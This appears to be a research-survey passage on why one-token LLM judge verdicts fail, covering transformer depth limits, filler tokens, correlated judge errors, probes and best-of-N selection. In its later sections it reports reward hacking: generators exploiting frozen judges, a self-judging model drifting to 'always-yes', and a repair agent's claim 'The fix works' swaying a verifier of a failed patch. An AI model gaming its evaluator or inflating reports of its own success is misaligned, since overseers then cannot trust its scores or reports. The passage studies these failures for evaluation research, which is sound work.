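*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how much a model gains from different amounts of writing. In it, a transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including which way it moved along the tape. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get that position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote at that step.

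The difficult part is recognizing the same place. Attention computes averages, so at token i the position x appears as x/i, and the same position looks different at different tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by converting x/i and 1/i into a vector that depends only on x:

φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2)

The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if the positions are equal and smaller otherwise. It is 0.99 for positions 2 and 3, but for positions 100 and 101 it differs from 1 by only about five billionths, far too little for 16-bit numbers to represent. The construction shows that suitable weights exist if precision grows with the input, but a trained model is unlikely to work this way.

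The results depend on how the number of written tokens grows with the input's length, n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | little more, if anything |
| About n | anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading of the input, and some harder problems |
| Any fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P |

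For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, roughly the number of tokens in a short sentence. So in theory, a judge that writes one short sentence before its verdict gains almost nothing over one that answers immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem on which so few steps would help.

No fixed limit on reasoning is enough for every problem either. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that transformers can solve more problems if the number of tokens they write grows even slightly faster with input length, as long as that number grows at least as fast as the input. For example, some problems with inputs of length n need more than about n tokens, but no more than about n^1.01.

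Another limit on a single forward pass doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply that if a transformer writes nothing before its answer, a Turing machine can simulate it in roughly n² steps on an input of length n. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in roughly n², so a single forward pass can't solve them for every input length. Unlike the TC0 bound, which limits how many steps can happen one after another, this one limits the total amount of computation.

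Some newer architectures avoid the limit on depth without writing readable text. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, they update their internal state repeatedly or feed continuous "thought tokens" back in as input instead of words. A verdict from such a model may look like a one-token verdict, but the number of layers used to compute it isn't fixed.

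### Long inputs and short ones

The limit applies only to inputs that are long enough, and the theorem doesn't say how long that is. Merrill and Sabharwal point out in the 2022 paper that a transformer may easily solve small cases of a problem that it can't solve in general. Such a theorem can therefore mean little in practice. The AC0 result, for example, implies that a fixed-precision model can't tell whether most of the words in a list are "yes" for lists of every length, but a model could still get every list of ten words right.

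A model with dozens of layers has more than enough depth for the four-line program. If it gets such a program wrong, the cause must be something other than depth, for example what it learned during training.

The theorem also concerns getting every case right, and a judge can be useful without doing that. Suppose the last line of a long program combines two earlier values with "and" or "or", each equally often. If the two values are independent and each is 1 half of the time, the result is 1 in 75% of the cases with "or" and 25% of those with "and". A judge that reads only the last line and expects 1 after "or" and 0 after "and" is right 75% of the time. Its AUROC for the claim "the result is 1" is also 0.75, although it does not trace the rest of the program. An AUROC well above 0.5 on a P-complete problem therefore does not contradict the theorem.

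### Parallel shortcuts

A magician puts a ball under one of five cups and shuffles the cups 1,000 times. To check the claim that the ball ended up under the third cup, an observer would follow it through the shuffles one at a time. But any two consecutive shuffles have the same effect as a single shuffle. If the first swaps cups 1 and 2, and the next swaps cups 2 and 3, together they move the first cup to third place, the second to first place and the third to second place. A parallel machine can combine all the shuffles in pairs, which leaves 500, then combine those in pairs, and so on. It needs 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 rounds for a million.

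*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that this method works for every finite automaton, which is a process that has a fixed number of possible states and moves to the next one according to its current state and the next input. A transformer can reproduce T steps of an automaton with a number of layers that grows only with log T. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for any T. This is true of the process with three or four cups, but not with five, unless TC0 and NC1, two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different, are the same.

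The modular sum also has a constant-depth shortcut, so the theory does not predict a length at which verdicts on it must fail. This is a serious problem for the simple form of the hypothesis. If unwritten steps made verdicts fail only because the network has too few layers, a chain of 1,000 steps with a shortcut could be easier to judge than a chain of 100 steps without one.

Ordinary programs benefit less from these shortcuts than automata do. In the general construction, the network's width grows with the square of the number of states. A program with three variables that each range from 0 to 99 has a million possible states, so the construction would need on the order of a trillion units per layer. Some programs have a simpler structure that a network could exploit, but others may have no practical shortcut.

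A model also has to learn a shortcut before it can use one. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on many automata and found that they did learn shortcuts, but these often gave wrong results on sequences of lengths not seen in training. A language model that judges short loops correctly may therefore fail on longer ones, even though its architecture would allow it to succeed.

### What the model computes while reading

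In the forward pass that produces a verdict, every token of the question and the output goes through all the layers, and the computation at the last token can use the results. A longer text therefore gives the model more computation, but the added computation runs in parallel. Each layer can use only what the layer below has produced, so the longest chain of dependent steps has one step per layer, whether the prompt has 10 tokens or 10,000.

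Like the table for the modular sum, a written solution makes a long chain of steps unnecessary. The model can check all the lines at once, which takes constant depth even for a program with a million lines. So the depth argument applies to results given without the working, and gives almost no reason to doubt one-token verdicts on fully worked solutions.

The order of the prompt also affects how much a model can compute before it answers. Language models use causal masking, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. A model can therefore use a program's input while it processes the program only if the input comes first. Similarly, if a solution comes before its question, the model can't compare the two while it processes the solution, and has to make all the comparisons at the few tokens that follow. A developer can partly avoid this by repeating the solution after the question.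 According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers without causal masking can solve strictly more problems than those with it, as long as neither writes anything before answering.

Even meaningless extra tokens can increase how much a model can compute before it answers. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers with logarithmic precision can carry out any computation in TC0 if they have enough of these tokens. The tokens let the model do more work in parallel, but they can't take it beyond TC0 because the number of layers stays the same.

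### Measurements without written reasoning

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, measured what large open models can work out before they write anything. They used four kinds of question:

- One fact and a sum: Mozart's age at death plus 93.
- Two facts and a sum: the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon.
- Two steps of recall: the last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state.
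- A chain of equations: if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? (Here ab and da are the names of variables.)

Finding the answer to the last question, 164, takes two multiplications and two subtractions. The models had to answer at once, either directly after the question or after filler such as dots or "1 2 3 4 5". The table gives the percentage of correct answers without filler and with an amount of filler that worked well.

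| Question | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact and a sum | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Two facts and a sum | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 24 |
| Two facts and a sum | Kimi K2 | 27 | 36 |
| Two facts and a sum | Kimi K2.5 | 39 | 48 |
| Two steps of recall | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| Two steps of recall | Kimi K2 | 69 | 75 |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |
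| Chain of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31 | 46 |

Current models reach their practical limits long before the theoretical one. DeepSeek V3 has more than 40 layers, yet it got more than two thirds of the equations with only four steps wrong when it had to answer directly. Filler nearly doubled its score without adding layers, so a lack of layers can't explain its failures on many of these questions.

Filler did not help every model. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the recall questions but did not improve on addition. Filler before the question did not help, as one would expect from causal masking, because the model cannot use the question when it processes those earlier tokens.

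Brauer and colleagues also converted the model's internal state at each layer and token into the words or numbers it would have produced if it had stopped there. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations without filler, the early values of the chain appeared in the earlier layers and the answer in the later ones, all at the position of the answer. The layers carried out the steps in order, as the depth argument assumes. With filler, the same values appeared in the same order of layers, but spread across the filler tokens. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

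When the model wrongly answered a question that required recalling two atomic numbers and adding them, it had usually recalled both numbers but failed to add them. Its internal state still contained the two numbers, but not their sum.

To test whether the model used what it had computed at the filler tokens, Brauer and colleagues replaced the keys and values stored at those tokens with those from another question. On questions with one fact and a sum, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler tokens therefore contributed to the answer, though the model also relied on other parts of the prompt.

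### How far the limit has moved, and where verdicts should fail

These measurements do not show how fast the ability has grown, because they cover only a few models and were not designed to track progress over time. Without filler, Kimi K2.5 scored about 12 points higher than the earlier Kimi K2 on two facts and a sum, and about 13 points higher on the equations. But K2.5 was also trained in written reasoning, and two versions are too few to establish a trend.

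Models' ability to benefit from filler seems to be new. Brauer and colleagues cite earlier work in which dots didn't help commercial models, and later tests by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which filler did help newer models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts rose from 18% to 34% with 300 counting tokens. A model that gives a wrong verdict may therefore give the right one if some dots are added before the verdict, and its successor may give the right one without them. The dots would be part of the prompt, so the model would still write only one token. Brauer and colleagues tested answers rather than verdicts, so it is not yet known whether verdicts improve as much.

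A simple calculation shows what such scores could mean for a judge. Suppose a model silently works out its own result, says yes if the proposed answer matches it, and never happens to make the same mistake as the answer it is judging. If it gets the right result with probability q, it accepts a share q of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, so its AUROC is:

AUROC = (1 + q) / 2

With DeepSeek V3's scores on the equations, this gives 0.66 without filler and 0.81 with it. Real verdicts could be better, because a rough estimate is enough to reject a result that is far too large. They could also be worse, because the model has to make the comparison as well as the calculation.

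The assumption about mistakes fails when a model answers without reasoning and then judges its own answer in one pass. If it repeats the calculation that produced a wrong number, it gets that number again and accepts it. In the extreme case, it accepts every answer it gives, and the AUROC of its verdicts is 0.5 however often those answers are right. A model's one-token verdicts on computed results should therefore be more useful for another model's answers, or for answers it reached by writing out its reasoning, than for answers it gave directly.

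## What the verdict follows when it does not follow correctness

A model that can't work out a result in one forward pass still gives "Yes" some probability, which must then depend on something other than the result. Models also misjudge outputs that take almost no computation to check, such as the streaming bill that counted $10 "each" as $10 in total for two services. The verdict may follow the wording around an output, repeat a mistake the judge shares with the author, or fail to reflect something the model has computed. It may also work well on ordinary outputs but fail on those a system has picked because the judge rates them highly.

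These causes need different remedies. Adding a second judge doesn't help if both judges read the same misleading note, and any misconception they share will remain after the note is removed.

### The agent's remarks and the patch

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model as a verifier for software repair. An agent receives a bug report from a real Python project and submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. The agent's log contains its thoughts, its actions and the output of its commands. The verifier reads the bug report, the log and the patch, and answers YES or NO without running anything. The team used the two-answer score and fine-tuned the verifier on 5,700 attempts, half of them successful.

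The verifier then chose among 26 attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. A single attempt fixed 34.4% of the bugs, and a perfect verifier would have reached 64.4%. The team also trained a version that read only the patch:

| What the verifier reads | Verdicts that are right | Bugs fixed by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Log and patch | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

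Without the log, the gain over a single attempt shrank from 8.4 points to 3.2. Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on features other than the patch, such as the agent's thoughts, even though the patch alone determines whether the bug is fixed.

In one failed attempt to repair SymPy, a mathematics library, the verifier's verdict was YES. The two passages that received the highest average attention when it produced that verdict were both the agent's own account of its success. One listed the steps the agent had completed, including "Ensured edge cases are handled", and the other began "Great! The fix works."

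This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the verifier relied more on the thoughts than on the patch. Removing the log also removes the output of the agent's commands, and test results are good evidence of correctness. Because the team retrained the verifier, the drop shows that the log contains useful information but doesn't show how the original verifier used it. A passage can also receive a lot of attention without changing the answer.

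A verdict that partly follows the agent's remarks can still be useful. Choosing attempts by running tests written by another model fixed 43.7% of the bugs, about as many as choosing with the verifier, and combining the two methods fixed 51.0%. On most problems, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the best correct patch from the best incorrect one, so the verifier's score often had to break ties.

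When written reasoning misleads a judge of factual answers, it seems to matter little who wrote it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* reports that showing the judge a chain of reasoning changed its pass rates in much the same way whether the judge or another model had written the answer.

### Mistakes that the judge shares with the author

Aksu derives the odds formula by assuming that the verifier's errors are independent of the generator's, both among correct outputs and among wrong ones. If they aren't independent, the verifier's acceptance rate for wrong outputs depends on which model wrote them.

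Suppose a model answers 550 of 1,000 questions correctly. In an earlier test on other models' answers, the judge accepted 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. At those rates, it would accept 440 correct and 90 wrong answers from this model, so 83% of the accepted answers would be correct. But if the judge makes many of the same mistakes as this model, it may accept 60% of the wrong answers, or 270 of them, and only 62% of the accepted answers would be correct.

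Adding a second judge has the same problem. Suppose each judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, and the system keeps only the answers that both accept. The result depends on the correlation between their errors, which the table assumes is the same for correct and wrong answers:

| Correlation of errors | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share correct | Second judge multiplies the odds by |
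|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 352 | 18 | 95.1% | 4.0 |
| 0.21 | 370 | 33 | 91.8% | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 396 | 54 | 88.0% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 440 | 90 | 83.0% | 1.0 |

The value of 0.21 is the average correlation between ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which measured errors on datasets of human preferences. Aksu also gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated committee is worth:

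effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

At a correlation of 0.21, ten equally accurate judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and adding more judges cannot raise that number above 4.8.

The evidence is mixed on whether taking the judge from another company avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong on a multiple-choice question. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, however, the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider.

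*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge. Its possible explanations include shared training, unstated scoring conventions, and disagreement among the human raters. Some apparent errors may therefore come from the labels, and changing the judge would not remove them.

### A model's own outputs and those of others

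*When Does Verification Pay Off?* had twelve models from four families check one another's solutions. Verifiers tended to accept wrong solutions from their own model or family. The more closely a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more of the solver's wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from a verifier from another family.

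*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested self-verification on questions about medical images. After statistical adjustment, the odds that the verifier was wrong were 56 times higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. At that ratio, a verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers would accept about 75% of wrong ones. But a verifier that accepts nearly every answer would show the same imbalance when judging any model's output, so the figure doesn't establish that the model favours its own mistakes.

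Poor judging can be mistaken for self-preference, because a model writes more wrong answers to questions it finds hard and may also judge anyone's answers to those questions poorly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by comparing a judge's votes for its own response with its votes for another model's response in cases where self-preference is impossible. With this control, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, but they accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

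A model may also be right to prefer its own answers if they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference as the difference between the judge's scores for its own responses and reference scores for their quality.

Making the judge solve the problem first does not remove shared errors. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judge answered the question and then used its own answer as a reference. This made it much better at recognising wrong answers when its own answer was right, but made its verdicts worse when its own answer was wrong, because it could reject a correct answer for disagreeing with its mistake.

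### Information that does not reach the token

Probes on code sometimes find information in a model's activations that its yes/no answer doesn't reflect. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) looked in Qwen3-8B for a more general signal of whether the model is on the right track.

They built it from a game. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. If the rule is to use a dash, a player who has worked it out might write "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The words before the dash come before success, and the words after it come after success. The team ran the conversations through Qwen and compared its activations on the two groups of words:

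v = average of h(t) after the rule is satisfied − average of h(t) before

Here h(t) is the activation at token t in one layer, and v is the value axis. To score a new text, the team averages the cosine similarity between h(t) and v over the text's tokens. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match.

The axis was also related to the model's confidence on tasks unlike the game. Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen 455 AIME problems, asked whether each of its answers was correct, and sampled 100 replies. Measured just before the reply, the axis separated answers that Qwen mostly called correct from the rest with an AUROC above 0.75. This AUROC measures how well the axis matches Qwen's verdicts, not whether the answers were actually correct.

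Adding a multiple of v to the activations made Qwen say "yes" more often when asked whether an answer was correct, and less often when asked whether it was incorrect. The axis can therefore change the verdict, not just make the word "yes" more likely.

The team also compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with corrupted versions. Correct code scored higher on average for every kind of corruption. The difference was 1.05 standard deviations when they shuffled the lines and 0.69 when they replaced variable names with single letters. It was smaller for realistic bugs and syntax errors, which leave the program looking much the same.

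Renaming variables consistently doesn't change what a program does, so the difference of 0.69 can't be due to correctness. The axis seems to depend at least partly on how orderly or familiar the code looks, and a verdict might too.

Training can also attach a high value to something irrelevant. When the team trained copies of Qwen to prefer a particular word, the value along the axis tended to rise on that word. Asking a copy to use its preferred word in function and variable names made it write fewer comments, as did adding v to the activations.

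The study covers one model. It shows that the model has an internal axis related to confidence, but it doesn't test whether this axis predicts correctness better than the one-token verdict does. Zhuang and colleagues' trained token gained more than the untrained "Yes" on contest problems, which is better evidence that a verdict can leave out usable information.

### Outputs chosen for their high scores

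A score can rank outputs almost perfectly and still be unreliable for picking the best of a large number. Suppose half of all outputs are wrong, and every correct output scores above every wrong one, except for a rare kind of wrong output that scores highest of all. If one in 1,000 outputs is of this kind, the AUROC is 0.998. Best-of-N selection picks such an output whenever at least one is present, and the chance of that is 1.6% among 16 outputs and 87% among 2,048.

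Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, illustrate the effect with a toy experiment. Each task has a hidden program made of four operations, such as "add 1" or "square". A candidate program's true quality is the share of eight test inputs for which it gives the right output. The judge is a simple statistical model, not a language model. It learns from 1,000 labelled random programs and sees only a program's length and which operations and pairs of operations it contains. The team compared the programs this judge chose with those chosen by running every candidate:

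| Candidates | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the shallow judge | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Soundness is the shallow judge's result divided by the perfect judge's. With one candidate, soundness is 1.00 because both judges must choose the same program, so the score is not evidence of skill. With 2,048 candidates, the program chosen by running them all passed 83.1% of the tests, while the shallow judge's choice passed 10.4%. That was slightly better than the 7.9% for a random program, but worse than the shallow judge's choices from about 512 candidates.

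Random noise in the scores would not produce such a decline. If scores and true quality follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, Reddy M and Karmakar show that:

expected quality of the chosen output = ρ × expected highest score

Both quantities are measured in standard deviations from their averages. With ρ = 0.5, the judge gives half the gain of a perfect judge, and more candidates always help. A decline occurs only if the judge systematically overrates some kind of output.

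In a larger set of about 10 billion possible programs, the shallow judge's results levelled off instead of falling significantly, and a stronger statistical judge's results kept improving up to 4,096 candidates.

The team also tested language models that scored Python programs without running them. On a set of basic programming problems, Claude Haiku 4.5's soundness fell from 0.835 to 0.729 as the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 0.855 to 0.821, which could be due to chance. Ordinary sampling can produce misleading programs without anyone writing deceptive ones. On 13% of the problems where candidates differed in quality, it produced at least one program that the weaker judge scored at 0.8 or more even though the program passed no more than 20% of its tests.

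### Training a judge to say yes

Training on a judge's scores repeatedly pushes the generator toward outputs the judge scores highly. If the judge and the generator are the same model, training can also raise the reward by making the judge more permissive.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) reports what seems to be this effect in Command R7B, a small Cohere model. The task was to follow instructions such as keeping to a length limit or avoiding a word. A stronger model turned each instruction into a checklist of yes/no questions, and Command R7B answered them about its own responses. Its reward rose with the number of yes answers. The prompt asked for only "yes" or "no", but the model may have reasoned first, so these may not be strictly one-token verdicts.

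After 400 training steps, performance on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% even though the measured reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this pattern "always-yes collapse". They say it happens because the judge starts out overconfident about the kinds of response the generator tends to write, and because the same update changes both the judge and the generator.

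Another of their experiments suggests that the second reason matters more. They used a fixed copy of the original model as the judge, which began with the same blind spots but could not become more permissive. After 200 steps, the trained model scored 73.8%, so it had neither improved nor collapsed. The comparison is not exact because the two runs had different numbers of steps.

The team tried four remedies. They trained the judge on examples with known labels, and on the model's recent responses whenever repeated votes gave a clear enough answer. They penalised yes votes on disputed items when a response had failed its checklist. They also increased the number of votes per item. IFEval scores after 100 steps were:

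| Training | IFEval |
|---|---|
| None | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.8% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| Recent responses added | 76.3% |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.0% |

IFEval has only 541 prompts, so chance could explain differences of less than a point between neighbouring rows. The runs were also much shorter than the one that collapsed, so it is uncertain whether the remedies would work in longer runs. Using a separate judge, GPT-OSS-20B, raised the score to 84.2% after 500 steps without any of the remedies.

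Freezing the judge prevents it from becoming more permissive, but the generator can still learn to exploit it. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a language model against a frozen learned judge, the judge's scores rose while the reward measured by running the code fell by 90%. When they instead updated the judge with real test results for 10% of outputs, the measured reward stayed six times as high as with the frozen judge.

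### Telling the causes apart

A high rate of wrong acceptances looks the same whatever produced it. To find the cause, an experimenter can change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface signs | remarks around the output | the output and the judge | the score follows the remarks |
| Shared errors | the author of the wrong outputs | the judge and the questions | the judge accepts more of its own wrong outputs |
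| Unexpressed information | the readout, from token to probe | the prompt and the forward pass | the probe ranks outputs correctly where the token fails |
| Selection pressure | the number of candidates | the judge and the generator | scores of chosen outputs rise while their true quality stalls or falls |
| Limited depth | the intermediate values supplied | the claim and the judge | the values make the verdict more accurate |

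For surface signs, the experimenter needs correct and wrong outputs, each with confident and doubtful remarks. Suppose a verifier of patches gives these average scores:

| | Confident remarks | Doubtful remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Wrong patch | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Changing the remarks moves the score by 0.30 to 0.40, while changing the patch moves it by 0.10 to 0.20. This verifier would score a wrong patch with confident remarks higher than a correct one with doubtful remarks. If changing the remarks did not change the score, the experimenter could rule them out and look for another cause.

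To test for shared errors, the experimenter can ask the judge each question without showing it an answer. If the judge gives the same wrong answer that it later accepts, a shared error is the likely explanation, as with the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. If it answers correctly but still accepts the wrong answer, the cause is probably something else. The judge should answer without writing out its reasoning, because the extra computation could be the only reason it answers correctly. Replacing the judge is a weaker test, because the new judge may share the error.

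A probe should be tested on whether it can rank outputs to the same problem by correctness, using problems it wasn't trained on. Otherwise it can succeed by detecting which problems are easy. The outputs should also look alike, since the value axis responded to a change of variable names. Even then, a successful probe doesn't show that the model normally uses the information, and a probe may fail because the information is in a form it can't detect.

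When a judge is used to select outputs, the experimenter has to label the selected outputs as well as a random sample. If the judge's AUROC is high on the random sample but the selected outputs are often wrong, the judge overrates a kind of wrong output that is too rare to lower the AUROC much. During training, the judge can become more permissive, the generator can learn to exploit it, or both. To tell which has happened, the experimenter can have the current judge score a fixed set of labelled outputs and the original judge score the current outputs. If the current judge accepts more of the wrong outputs in the fixed set than it used to, it has become more permissive. If the original judge accepts a growing share of the current outputs but their true quality doesn't improve, the generator has found outputs that the judge overrates.
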